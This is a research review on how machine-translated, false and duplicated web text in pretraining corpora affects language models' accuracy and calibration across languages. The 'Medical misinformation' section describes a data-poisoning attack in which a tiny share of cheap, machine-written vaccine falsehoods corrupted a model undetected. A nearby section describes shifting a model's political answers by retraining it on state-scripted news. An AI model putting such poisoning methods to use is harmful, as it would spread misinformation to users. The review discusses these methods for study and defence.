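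This method could increase the share of machine-translated text in a corpus. In the four languages tested, the classifier could tell the translated passages apart from web pages almost perfectly, and it may have done so partly by recognising traces of translation software. If so, it would favour machine-translated web pages over native ones. To make the classifier less dependent on Cosmopedia's style, Zhu and colleagues added the highest-scoring web pages to the good examples and retrained it. Their evaluation measured test scores but not how many of the chosen pages were translations.

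### Grammar, idioms and local knowledge

Native text seems to matter most for skills that models can't learn from an English source. In *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, Velasco and Roque trained models of 124, 355 and 774 million parameters on Indonesian or Tamil. Some learned only from native text (4.3 billion tokens in Indonesian and 5 billion in Tamil). Others learned from OPUS-MT translations of English web pages and Wikipedia articles (2.9 billion tokens in Indonesian and 4.8 billion in Tamil). The researchers then continued training on 1 billion tokens of native Indonesian text or 2.5 billion tokens of native Tamil text.

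The table shows results for the largest models.

| Test (%) | Native only | Translations only | Translations, then native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian grammar | 57.4 | 49.7 | 54.5 |
| Tamil grammar | 70.9 | 62.8 | 72.8 |
| Indonesian inference | 56.6 | 61.6 | 61.4 |
| Tamil sentiment | 86.2 | 90.6 | 92.1 |
| Indonesian toxicity | 54.7 | 45.2 | 48.3 |

The grammar test pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one and measures how often the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. The Indonesian model trained only on translations did no better than guessing, which would score 50%. Further training on native text raised grammar scores by about 3 to 11 points, depending on the language and the model. In Tamil, models trained on translations first also predicted unseen native text better than the best native-only model, although they were trained on half as much native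 text.

Toxicity detection was the exception. Velasco and Roque report that models trained only on native text scored 3 to 11 points higher than models that had learned from translations, including those that later received native text. They attribute this to cultural knowledge, since people express contempt differently in different places. The Indonesian native-only models were also trained on more native text than the others, which may explain part of the gap.

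Before testing, all the models received further training on translated examples of each task. Models already pretrained on translated text may have learned more easily from these examples, which could help explain their good results on inference and sentiment. But the toxicity examples were also translated, and the models pretrained on native text still did better on that task.

In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl and colleagues compared models trained on two native Norwegian corpora with models trained on two sets of translations. The native-text models did better throughout training at completing Norwegian idioms. They also did better on quizzes from Norway's public broadcaster, which test factual knowledge and include questions about the country. Both results held in Bokmål and Nynorsk, the two written standards of Norwegian.

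The models trained on translations eventually did better on Norwegian adaptations of two English tests, one of common sense and one of elementary science. An accurate translation of an American science page can teach a model about photosynthesis in Norwegian, but it will contain little about Norwegian politics or television. The translated text may therefore have lacked the quiz answers, so the quiz results don't show that it contained errors.

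### Translating ordinary pages into English

In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, Kunz (2026) used less carefully selected text, training small English models (125 million parameters) on pages translated into English from 24 languages. The translations came from FineTranslations, a corpus of over a trillion tokens. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset* (2026), Hugging Face made the corpus by using Google's Gemma 3 27B to translate FineWeb2 pages in more than 500 languages.

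The source pages were not chosen for their educational value. Some may already have been machine-translated from English, which would make the new text a translation of a translation.

Kunz trained models on text machine-translated into English from each source language, using 100 megabytes and one gigabyte where the language had enough text, and compared them with models trained on the same amount of native English. Every model trained on translations had higher perplexity on native English, meaning that it predicted the text less well. With a gigabyte of training text, perplexity on ordinary English web pages was 15.3 for the native model and 21.0 for the best model trained on translations, which were from Swedish. The native model had an advantage on these pages because its training text came from the same corpus, but it also did best on news, travel guides and textbooks, by a smaller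 margin.

Training on translated text hurt grammar less. With 100 megabytes of text, the native model scored 67.1% on a test of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs, and the model trained on text translated from Swedish scored 67.7%. With a gigabyte, the native model scored highest at 75.4%, and the Swedish model was again closest at 74.4%.

Models predicted native English better, with lower perplexity, when Gemma had translated their source language well. A standard translation quality score correlated with perplexity at about −0.8 to −0.9. Translation quality had no clear relationship with grammar scores. Among models trained on a gigabyte of text, grammar scores were higher when the source language's syntax was more like English, with a correlation of 0.61.

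The pages also differed in subject, so these correlations don't prove that bad translation was the cause. The text translated from Telugu, for example, mentioned people's names far more often than native English web text. Kunz notes that translation into English is usually better than translation into smaller languages, so the loss could be larger for a model trained on text translated into Swahili. None of her tests measured factual accuracy.

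### Removing pages that mix languages

Another approach is to remove translations from an ordinary corpus and see what the model loses. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, did this for pages that contain English alongside French, German or Spanish. For each language, they combined 60 billion tokens from FineWeb2 with 60 billion tokens of English. A quick filter found pages that might contain both languages, and Llama 3.3 70B checked and sorted them.

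Pages that mixed two languages made up only about 2% of the corpus. Of these pages, 14% gave the same content in both languages, such as an Airbnb listing in French and English. Another 72% switched between languages without translating, and the rest combined unrelated text, such as an English article with a French software notice.

Shao and colleagues trained models of 1.35 billion parameters with and without the mixed-language pages. Removing the pages cut the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 on BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one. Restoring only the pages with parallel content raised the score to 20.2, while restoring only the language-switching pages raised it to 12.4. When asked to translate English into German, a model trained without any mixed-language pages produced German less than half the time and usually repeated the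 English.

Other skills hardly changed. On TruthfulQA, removing the mixed pages lowered the German score from 23.4% to 21.4%, but raised the Spanish score from 25.6% to 26.7% and the French score from 24.4% to 25.8%. These differences are small and go in both directions, so they are not evidence that the pages made the models more or less truthful.

The experiment has limited bearing on machine translation, because most machine-translated pages contain only one language. A German page translated from English stays in the corpus unless the English original is on the same page. Many of the parallel pages also came from careful sources, such as dictionaries and doctoral theses with abstracts in two languages. The result is more useful as a warning about filtering, because removing every page with visible translations also removes the text from which a model learns to translate.

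### What the experiments measured

Most of the tests were not about facts, and those that were mainly covered school science.

| Experiment | Facts and truthfulness | Language | Reasoning and other skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | School science, exam questions, TruthfulQA | French grammar and vocabulary | Inference, cause and effect, Indonesian culture |
| Idahl and colleagues | Exam questions, Norwegian quizzes | Fluency, Norwegian idioms | Common sense, reading, inference |
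| Zhu and colleagues | School science | No direct test | Cause and effect, choosing how a text continues |
| *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* | None | Grammar, predicting native text | Inference, sentiment, toxicity |
| Kunz | None | Grammar, predicting native text | None |
| Shao and colleagues | School science, TruthfulQA | Translation | Inference, answering from a given text |

None of these studies reports calibration. Perplexity is not a substitute, because it measures how well a model predicts text, not how confident the model is in its answers.

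Researchers could fill part of this gap without training new models, because Wang and colleagues, Shao and colleagues, and Kunz have all published theirs. Multiple-choice tests generally use the probability a model gives each option, and researchers could use the same probabilities to calculate an expected calibration error for each language. The results would be less informative where scores are close to guessing, since a weak model can be well calibrated just because its confidence is low.

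### Selected and found translations

The favourable results depend heavily on what the researchers translated. FineWeb-Edu and the highest-quality part of Nemotron-CC contain pages that classifiers picked from a much larger crawl, and Cosmopedia imitates textbooks. By contrast, the widely translated articles that Thompson and colleagues traced on the web gave advice on deciding to be happy or owning a boat. A Swahili model trained on translated biology lessons should answer biology questions better than one trained on translated lifestyle tips, even if the same software translated both.

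Translations found on the web are also likely to be of lower quality than those used in the experiments. All the experiments used neural systems, while many old web pages still contain the output of statistical ones. The Tamil models in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* may come closest to a test of bad translation. OPUS-MT scored only 4.6 BLEU from English to Tamil, against 38.7 to Indonesian, although such scores don't compare well between languages. The Tamil models still did well on sentiment, but nobody tested their factual knowledge. Good sentiment results don't show that the translations kept the facts right, since a translated phone review can stay enthusiastic while getting the battery life wrong.

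Developers who make their own translations also know which text is translated. They can train on it first and finish with native text, as Velasco and Roque did with good results. Translations already in a web corpus, by contrast, are usually unlabelled and mixed with other text.

HPLT 2.0, MADLAD-400 and most of the collections from which Wang and colleagues drew their ordinary text are web corpora, so they probably contain some found translations too. Selected translations may therefore beat "native" web text partly because that text includes bad machine translation. The favourable results are consistent with found translations doing harm, but also with found translations being harmless and the rest of the web text being poor.

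Experiments with deliberately false text more directly address the separate question of whether a model picks up individual false statements from its training text.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have compared models trained on equal amounts of native text, good translations and real machine-translated web pages. For Swahili, this would mean training one model on text that people wrote in Swahili, a second on modern translations of good English pages, and a third on pages that website owners translated by machine. Researchers could identify many of the machine-translated pages by looking for traces of translation plug-ins in the page code, although sites that use plug-ins may not be typical of machine-translated sites.

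The three models would show whether found translations are worse, but not why. To test whether the content or the translation is at fault, researchers could find the English originals of the web pages, translate them again with a modern system, and train a fourth model on the results. If this model made as many factual errors as the one trained on the found translations, the content would be the likely cause. If it made far fewer, the likely cause would be the old translations.

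The corpora would need similar subjects, page lengths and levels of duplication, and each model would need several training runs to show how much results vary by chance. Repeating the comparison with English text added to every corpus would also help, because real models nearly always train on some English, which might correct errors that a Swahili-only model would repeat.

Native speakers should write the questions, since translated tests can favour models trained on translations. The tests should include both open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and researchers should record the models' confidence as well as their accuracy. General tests might still miss the effect. With 500 questions and an accuracy of about 30%, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, so a few dozen learned falsehoods among thousands of facts would not show up.

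A more sensitive test would start from known translation errors. Suppose an English page says to take a medicine twice a day and the Swahili version says every two days. Researchers could ask each model how often to take it. If only the model trained on the found pages answered "every two days", and the same thing happened with many other errors, the test would link false answers to particular machine-translated pages.

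Computing power is probably not the main obstacle. Shao and colleagues used about 6,100 A100 GPU-hours to train each model on 143 billion tokens. At that rate, a run on 20 billion tokens would take about 860 GPU-hours, and three runs on each of four corpora would take less GPU time in total than training two of their models.

Finding enough native text is the harder problem. The best open collections of Swahili contain about 3.5 billion tokens, and nobody knows how much of that is native. A model trained on so little text may score close to guessing on factual questions, whether the text is native or translated. Researchers could use a larger language such as Indonesian, but the result might not hold for the languages where machine translation is most common. They could instead continue training an existing model that can answer many factual questions, but that model may already have been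 trained on the same machine-translated pages.

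## Experiments that train models on false, irrelevant or repeated text

The experiments with translated text could not show whether models picked up individual false statements, because nobody had checked which statements in those corpora were false. In other experiments, researchers have added known falsehoods, useless facts or repeated text to a model's training data and measured what the model learned. None of these experiments used machine-translated web pages, but together they test most of the steps by which such pages could make a model less truthful.

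### Four ways bad translations could cause false answers

A translation error can change a fact. OPUS-MT turned a stylish watch into a "drug watch" in Swedish, and Eurac Research reported "factual absurdities" in the machine-translated Greenlandic Wikipedia. Neither case shows how often such errors occur on ordinary web pages. Errors in names, numbers and negation are especially hard to spot because the sentence can still read well. If a Swahili translation of "do not give aspirin to children" leaves out the "not", a filter that checks fluency will let it through.

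An accurate translation can also carry a false claim into a language in which nobody had made it before.

If irrelevant text such as generic articles fills a corpus, a model trained on a fixed number of tokens sees each useful fact less often. It may not learn anything false from those articles, but it will guess at more of its answers.

During pretraining, copies of a text can count as independent support for its claims. A person who finds the same article on 30 websites can work out that 29 copied it, but pretraining includes no such check. Every copy left in the corpus therefore pushes the model towards the same claims.

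### Thirty copies of a falsehood

Suppose that 31 pages in a Swahili corpus say when a hospital opened. Thirty are copies of one badly translated article that gives the year as 1978. The other page gives the correct year, 1987. If a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its corpus, the probability it gives to the wrong year is

$$P(\text{1978}) = \frac{30}{30+1} \approx 0.97$$

If deduplication removes 29 of the copies, one page supports each year and the probability falls to one half.

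The calculation assumes that no other page, in any language, helps the model answer the question. It also assumes that the model has learned the frequencies exactly, that it ignores each page's style and source, and that the wording of the question doesn't favour either page. Post-training could change the answer.

Deduplication could also leave several versions of the article if different systems had translated it. If three versions with the same mistake remained, the wrong year would have a probability of 3/4.

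Removing copies can also make a model less accurate. If 30 sites had reprinted a correct notice from the health ministry and one page had the year wrong, deduplication would cut the model's probability of giving the correct year from 97% to 50%.

In the original example, the model is perfectly calibrated to its corpus, because about 97% of the 31 pages give the year 1978. But that year is wrong for the hospital, and the model's confidence in it is far too high. Over 100 questions like this one, a model that always gave its most likely answer would have an average confidence of 97% and an accuracy of zero, so its expected calibration error would be 0.97. After deduplication, it would choose between two equally likely answers and be right about half the time, so its calibration error would be near zero, even though it would have no more evidence about which year was correct.

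Copying therefore harms calibration to the extent that widely copied statements are false. If 97% of the statements supported by 30 copies were true, a model that based its confidence on the number of copies would be well calibrated.

Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining tends to produce calibration to the corpus. Training minimises a penalty, called cross-entropy loss, that is high when the model gives a low probability to text in the corpus. Suppose that a group of statements makes up 80% of the corpus but the model gives them a total probability of 70%. Scaling their probabilities up would reduce the penalty, so training should keep adjusting the model until the gap closes. For the set $A$ of statements to which the model gives a probability above a certain threshold, they write the gap as

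$$\delta = |\hat{p}(A) - p(A)|$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the model's probability and $p$ is the share of the training distribution. Nothing in this formula refers to the world outside the corpus. Their main theorems assume that every training statement is valid, but the scaling argument works equally well when some are false.

### Whether models follow the majority

The closest test of the calculation is Krestnikov's *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026). Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some corpora, while in others one false rule produced the same mistake in every wrong solution to a given type of problem.

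The main measure was the probability a model assigned to the correct solution, divided by the total probability it assigned to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that matched frequencies would score exactly 50%. The largest of the four main models, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0% when the errors were random. It scored 48.8% when the errors followed a consistent false rule, slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. The three smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution in either case.

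Krestnikov then added more wrong solutions for each correct one, using random errors and the 86-million-parameter model:

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Correct solution's share if the model matches frequencies | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

The model gave the errors somewhat less weight, but the correct solution still fared worse as the number of errors grew. Consistent errors did more damage. When 60% of the solutions followed a false rule, the model gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, the figure rose to 90%. These figures count how often the false solution was rated more probable, so they can't be compared directly with the 97% in the hospital example.

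The contrast persisted in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. With equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, the correct ones had a share of 54.5% to 56.8% when errors were random and 49.3% to 50.7% when errors followed one rule. Krestnikov originally proposed that models reject false systems that take more information to describe, but withdrew the claim after two experiments failed to confirm it. Errors that the model could predict from the problem did more harm than unpredictable ones, though the reason is unclear.

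In a part of the work closer to translation, Krestnikov made a false version of 20,000 paragraphs from the English Wikipedia by replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of true and false text gave the original paragraph the higher probability in only 45.9% to 48.7% of test pairs, so they showed no preference for the truth.

A translation system that misunderstands a technical term may well make the same mistake on every page. If most of the translated pages in a language came from one system, its errors would resemble the consistent substitutions. Pages from many systems might contain more varied errors, which a model could partly discount. This is speculation based on experiments with small models and artificial errors, but it suggests that researchers would need to measure how consistent translation errors are as well as count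 them.

The wording of the copies may also matter. In earlier work on invented biographies, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that a model could memorise facts that always appeared in the same wording yet be almost unable to use them to answer questions. Thirty exact copies of the hospital page might therefore teach a model to continue that page but not to answer questions about the hospital. Thirty differently worded versions would be more dangerous, and a duplicate filter would be less likely to remove them.

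### Medical misinformation

Deliberate falsehoods can affect a model even when they make up a tiny part of its training text. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular training corpus. Their central result, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, was that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8%. The million tokens came from 2,000 false articles that a language model wrote for about five dollars.

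The most popular open benchmarks for medical models failed to detect the damage in the corrupted models, according to NYU Langone, the hospital where the research took place. The translation experiments relied largely on general tests of this kind, so two models with similar scores could still differ in the specific false claims they make. Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. This check would work however the false statement had entered the model.

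The figure of 0.001% understates how much of the text on vaccines the attack may have supplied. Two thousand articles may be a substantial share of a corpus's text on vaccines, even if they are a negligible share of the whole. Machine-translated falsehoods would usually be spread over many subjects, with fewer on each.

The same fraction (0.001%) of the 3.5 billion tokens of Swahili in the best open collections would be 35,000 tokens, or about 70 articles of the length used in the attack. But there is no evidence that 70 articles would be enough to poison a model. Krestnikov cites work from 2025 which found that poisoning attacks need a nearly constant number of documents, whatever the size of the model. If the number of documents matters more than their share, a small corpus is less vulnerable to attacks and accidental errors than its size suggests.

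This experiment is good evidence that false text in a training corpus can cause harmful output, but weaker evidence about machine translation, because the articles were in fluent English and meant to mislead. A badly translated health page has no consistent message, so it might give the wrong dose in one sentence and be correct in the next.

### State-scripted news in Chinese

The best evidence on repeated text in real web crawls comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Chinese newspapers print state-scripted articles, and many websites carry the same text. The researchers searched the Chinese part of the CulturaX corpus for five-word sequences from these articles. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or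 institutions, the proportion reached 24% in some cases.

The difference between 1.64% and 24% matters for any kind of repeated text. A model's answer about a Chinese leader depends mainly on what the corpus contains about that leader. Average rates of duplication or machine translation could hide a similar concentration in a small language, where one translated health site might supply most of the text about a disease.

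Waight and colleagues also tested whether commercial models had memorised the scripted news. They gave each model the first half of a distinctive phrase, and the models produced the second half 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from general web text. Messing, a co-author, later repeated the test with newer models and found substantially higher rates.

Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on state-coordinated news to test whether this would change its answers. They then asked it questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and politics. After as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the training had no effect.

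The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems, which share more tokens with Chinese. If false statements spread in the same way, a bad Swahili page could influence answers in other languages, and correct English pages could help counteract the Swahili page. The hospital calculation leaves out both possibilities.

The rest of the evidence comes from finished models. Nine annotators, who did not know which model had written which answer, judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models' answers were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Waight and colleagues describe the international result as a correlation, and many differences between languages could contribute to it. The retraining test is stronger evidence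 of cause because it compares the same model before and after retraining.

Even so, the retraining test differs from ordinary pretraining because the model read the scripted news in a concentrated block at the end, whereas a web corpus would mix it with other text. Waight and colleagues measured how favourable the answers were, and a favourable answer can be true. They also did not report comparing repeated and deduplicated versions of the same news, so the result doesn't establish how much of the effect comes from repetition. The text was mostly native Chinese with a consistent political slant, while translated web pages have no common slant. In both cases, though, many websites carry text from a few sources, and the copies reach training corpora.

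### Rare facts and useful repetition

Repetition can also make a model more accurate. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) introduced the lower limit on errors about facts that appear only once in the training text. They found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that tend to appear more often.

The later paper by Kalai and colleagues extends this result by comparing the task of writing a statement with the task of judging whether a statement is valid. Any language model can be used as a judge by accepting statements to which it gives a probability above some threshold. The paper proves that if the judge is tested on half valid statements and half random errors, the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate as a judge, less correction terms. Ignoring those terms, a model that misjudges 10% of the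 statements should write false ones at least about 20% of the time. A model can't tell whether a birthday it has never seen is correct, so it will also make errors when it writes one.

For arbitrary facts, the minimum error rate that holds with at least 99% probability is

$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, sr is the share of them whose fact appears only once, $|E|$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question and $\delta$ is the calibration gap. For birthdays, $|E|$ is 364. If 20% of examples are the only mention of someone's birthday and the model is perfectly calibrated, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 18% with 100 million examples and about 8% with one million. With 10,000 examples it sets no minimum. The theorem is therefore least informative about languages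 with very little text, although there is no reason to expect models to do better in them.

The formula also suggests that copying could reduce hallucination. If a corpus states 100 facts once each, every one is a rare fact. If each page is then copied once, every fact appears twice, so none is rare and the formula's minimum disappears. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to copies, since it assumes that each example is an independent draw. But Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that repeating true statements reduced hallucination in small models.

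Researchers first trained very simple models, which predict each word from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the models' output rose from about 0% to about 50%. They then trained four neural language models on invented biographies and found the same relationship. In one of these models, T5-Small, giving extra weight to 5% of the biographies in the last third of training cut hallucination by about 40%. The extra training made the model overconfident about those biographies, so it produced them more often and attempted facts it had barely learned less often.

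Along with this improvement, the model's calibration got worse and its accuracy stopped improving. Without the repetition, the model kept getting slightly better at answering direct questions but also kept hallucinating more. The result also depended on the type of model. In the two GPT-2 models, whose basic design is closer to today's chatbots, repetition late in training increased hallucination, and repetition at the start reduced it by only 8% to 10%.

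Miao and Kearns argue that their results challenge the practice of removing all duplicates. However, every biography in their training data was true by construction. Giving mistranslated biographies the same extra weight would presumably make a model more confident in the errors. Miao and Kearns also trained existing models on a narrow set of facts, and they acknowledge that heavy repetition could interfere with learning general rules.

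Researchers have debated the effects of duplicated text since at least 2021, and *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) describes the role of repetition as still unresolved, with studies of different models and corpora often in conflict. It cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts into pretraining at intervals. The model learned a little from each exposure and then partly forgot it. This pattern would favour any statement that kept reappearing, whether true or false.

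*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared how often facts appeared in a real multilingual model's pretraining corpus with how often the model recalled them at successive points in training. In each language, the model was more likely to recall frequent facts correctly, and this pattern emerged early. This is a correlation, and frequent facts may also be easier. It still gives some support to using accurate translations in languages with little text, because they could repeat facts that native pages state only once.

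### Text that is useless but not false

Much of the translated text that Thompson and colleagues traced was generic advice, which may contain few errors but also few facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much of a model's capacity such text takes up. They trained models on invented biographies containing facts such as birth dates, universities and employers, then estimated how many bits of this information the models had stored. After 1,000 exposures to each fact in varied wording, a model could store about two bits per parameter. They estimated that, at that rate, a model with seven billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. With only 100 exposures per fact, capacity was about one bit per parameter.

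They then made seven-eighths of the training tokens junk. In most of these tests, the junk was biographies of other invented people, drawn from a pool of 100 million. The pool was so large that the model saw most of these people no more than once and learned almost nothing about them. The table compares how much useful knowledge the model stored with how much a model stored after seeing the same facts 100 times without junk.

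| Junk text | Exposures to each useful fact | Capacity for useful facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random facts about 100 million people | 100 | Up to 20 times lower |
| Same | 300 | 3 times lower |
| Same | 600 | 1.5 times lower |
| Same | 1,000 | 1.3 times lower |
| The same facts about 1,000 people, repeated | 100 | Unchanged |
| Random facts, with a marker on useful text | 100 | 2 times lower |
| Same, with a marker | 300 | Unchanged |

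To keep the number of exposures to each useful fact at 100, the researchers had to train eight times as long as they would have without the junk. A developer with a fixed computing budget could not extend training this way, so the junk would also make the useful facts appear less often.

Different kinds of machine-translated web text fit different rows of the table. Articles on deciding to be happy repeat the same few ideas, so they are more like the repetitive junk that did no harm. Translated shop listings, with thousands of product names and serial numbers, are more like the random facts. Neither comparison is exact, because a model also learns grammar and vocabulary from web pages, whereas it learned nothing from the junk biographies that it didn't also learn from the useful ones.

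Allen-Zhu and Li added a special token to the start of each useful biography, and the model learned by itself that text with this token was worth remembering. They therefore propose putting a page's domain name, such as wikipedia.org, at the start of its text. For a small language, developers could do this for a few sites that native speakers trust, which would be much easier than detecting machine translation on every page. Wikipedia's domain name would be less helpful in languages where Wikipedia itself is full of bad translations.

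Limited capacity may also be a smaller problem for the largest models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. The share of facts that models had stored was only about 5 percentage points lower for the least-visited pages, but the gap was far larger when models had to recall stored facts directly. Recall was also harder when a question was worded differently from the text from which the model had learned the fact. If this holds for smaller languages, translated text could help or harm recall by changing how facts are worded, even when the model has plenty of capacity.

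### When models discount unreliable text

Several experiments suggest that models don't treat all training text alike. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented two conflicting life stories for each of 1,000 people. They wrote one version in the style of a newspaper and the other in the style of a novel, with five wordings of each, and trained Llama 2 7B on both. The trained model gave the newspaper version the higher probability in 63.9% of test statements, where 50% would mean no preference. The figure was 60.7% for newspaper style over social media style and 59.5% for good spelling over bad. In another family of models, the preference for newspaper style over social media style grew with model size. Two Chinese models also had this preference.

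These preferences were modest and varied by type of fact. Models favored correctly spelled text 74.5% of the time for birth dates but only 48.1% for university subjects. Old, garbled machine translation might be at a similar disadvantage to misspelled text. Modern machine translation seldom misspells words and often reads like a newspaper, so a preference for formal style could make a model more likely to accept the translation's errors. Li and colleagues did not compare translated text with native text.

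A model may learn to discount a source because the source disagrees with most other text. Li and colleagues attached made-up newspaper names to conflicting facts and varied how much other text supported each group of newspapers. When support was equal, the model showed no preference. When one group agreed with most of the other text, the model also favoured that group's version of new facts that no other text supported. Enough contrary examples could even reverse the model's preference for newspapers over novels. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) had already proposed, in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, that training could teach a model which sources to trust.

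Pretraining may encourage this because, if false statements cluster on certain pages, a model that has met one falsehood on a page can better predict the rest by expecting more. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) looked for such clustering in news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Pairs of false events in the same article were rare, but about twice as common as expected by chance (0.09% against 0.044%). However, an event labelled "false" can be one that the article correctly reports did not happen. The result therefore supports the idea of clustering but does not show that inaccurate statements cluster in the same way.

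Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models on conflicting claims in English. The models favoured information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media, but repeating the claim from the less credible source reversed the preference. This is direct evidence that models can treat repetition as support for a claim. Because the claims were in the prompt, the experiment doesn't show what happens during training.

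Models' preference for sources that agree with the majority could reduce the effect of machine-translation errors in some languages and increase it in others. In English or French, where people wrote most of the text, a model might learn that pages with the marks of bad translation often contradict other pages, and give them less weight. In a language where such pages make up most of the corpus and repeat the same errors, accurate pages originally written in that language would contradict the majority, so the model might give them less weight instead.

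## Accuracy, hallucination and confidence across languages in current models

The experiments with planted falsehoods mostly used small models and artificial text. Finished models are closer to what people use, and comparisons show that they are usually less accurate in languages such as Tamil, Swahili and Icelandic than in English. Their confidence often drops less than their accuracy. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of machine translation.

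### The same questions in 14 languages

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 decision models, which are language models trained further to choose between given options and assign a probability to each. A company might use one to decide which department should handle a customer's message, or whether a request is harmful. Other software then acts on the probability, for instance by accepting answers above a set confidence and passing the rest to a person. Nobody reads the accepted answers before they are used, so misplaced confidence can go unnoticed.

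The 25 models were among the top 27 open ones on a public leaderboard in November 2026. The leaderboard tests them only in English. Du and colleagues gave them 1,880 English questions and 23,746 matching versions in 13 other languages, so that a language would not look worse merely because its questions were harder. They then compared the change in confidence with the change in accuracy:

$$\text{Gap} = \Delta\text{confidence} - \Delta\text{accuracy}$$

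In Arabic, for example, accuracy was 4.1 percentage points lower than in English but confidence was only 1.8 points lower, so overconfidence was 2.3 points higher. The table shows the averages over all 25 models. Its last column concerns answers that pass a confidence threshold set in English.

| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Growth in overconfidence | Accepted answers that are right |
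|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | +2.7 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | +3.5 | 90.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | +2.7 | 91.8% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | +2.0 | 91.3% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | +2.3 | 92.4% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | +1.2 | 93.1% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | +0.8 | 93.6% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | +0.3 | 93.8% |
| Average of 13 languages | −3.5 | −1.8 | +1.6 | 92.6% |

Every model lost accuracy in every language, and overconfidence grew in 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language. The models had been close to calibrated in English, where their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 0.4 points.

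The loss depended heavily on the task. On knowledge questions, accuracy fell by 6.5 points (20 in Tamil) and confidence by 3.3. On reasoning, both fell by 1.4 points. Performance barely fell on sorting texts by topic, but it fell by 9.8 points on judging whether one sentence follows from another. That last task needs little outside knowledge, so missing or false facts can't fully explain the loss. The models also seem to be worse at processing the languages themselves.

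Malay lost the least, although it has far less web text than German or Chinese. It is closely related to Indonesian and uses the Latin alphabet, which may have helped.

### An English threshold in Tamil

For each model, Du and colleagues found the lowest confidence threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right. About 85% of English answers met that threshold. In Tamil, 80% met it, but only 90.0% of those were right. For every 1,000 questions, that means about 43 wrong answers accepted in English and 80 in Tamil.

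A developer can set a separate confidence threshold for Tamil. Du and colleagues used 500 labelled questions in a language to bring the accuracy of accepted answers back to almost 95%. But the models then accepted only 60% of Tamil answers, which would send many more to a person. The higher threshold rejects so many answers because confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil.

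The researchers used the same 500 questions to rescale each model's probabilities with a single number per language, a method called temperature scaling. This cut the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 4.1% to 2.9% without changing any answers. Some of the calibration error can therefore be corrected with little computation, whatever caused it.

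### Gemma and Qwen in Tamil

In Tamil, losses differed sharply by base model. The eight models built on Qwen3.8, from the Chinese company Alibaba, lost 15.4 points on average, while the 13 built on Google's Gemma 4 lost 4.0. Every Qwen3.8-based model lost at least 13.6 points, and none of the 17 other models lost more than 5.7. One developer had released a model on each base, and its Qwen3.8 version lost 15.0 points while its Gemma 4 version lost 3.0. In German, Spanish and Malay, no group lost more than 2.2 points.

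The models already differed before they were trained to make decisions. When Du and colleagues tested the original models, Gemma 4 lost 3.9 points in Tamil, Qwen3.8 lost 21.4 and the older Qwen3.5 lost 16.3, but the two published decision models based on Qwen3.5 lost only 4.6. This comparison is approximate because the original models ran with different software, but it suggests that later training can reverse most of such a loss. Du and colleagues couldn't reproduce that result, as their own version of Qwen3.5 still lost 9.6 points with 12 times their usual amount of training data.

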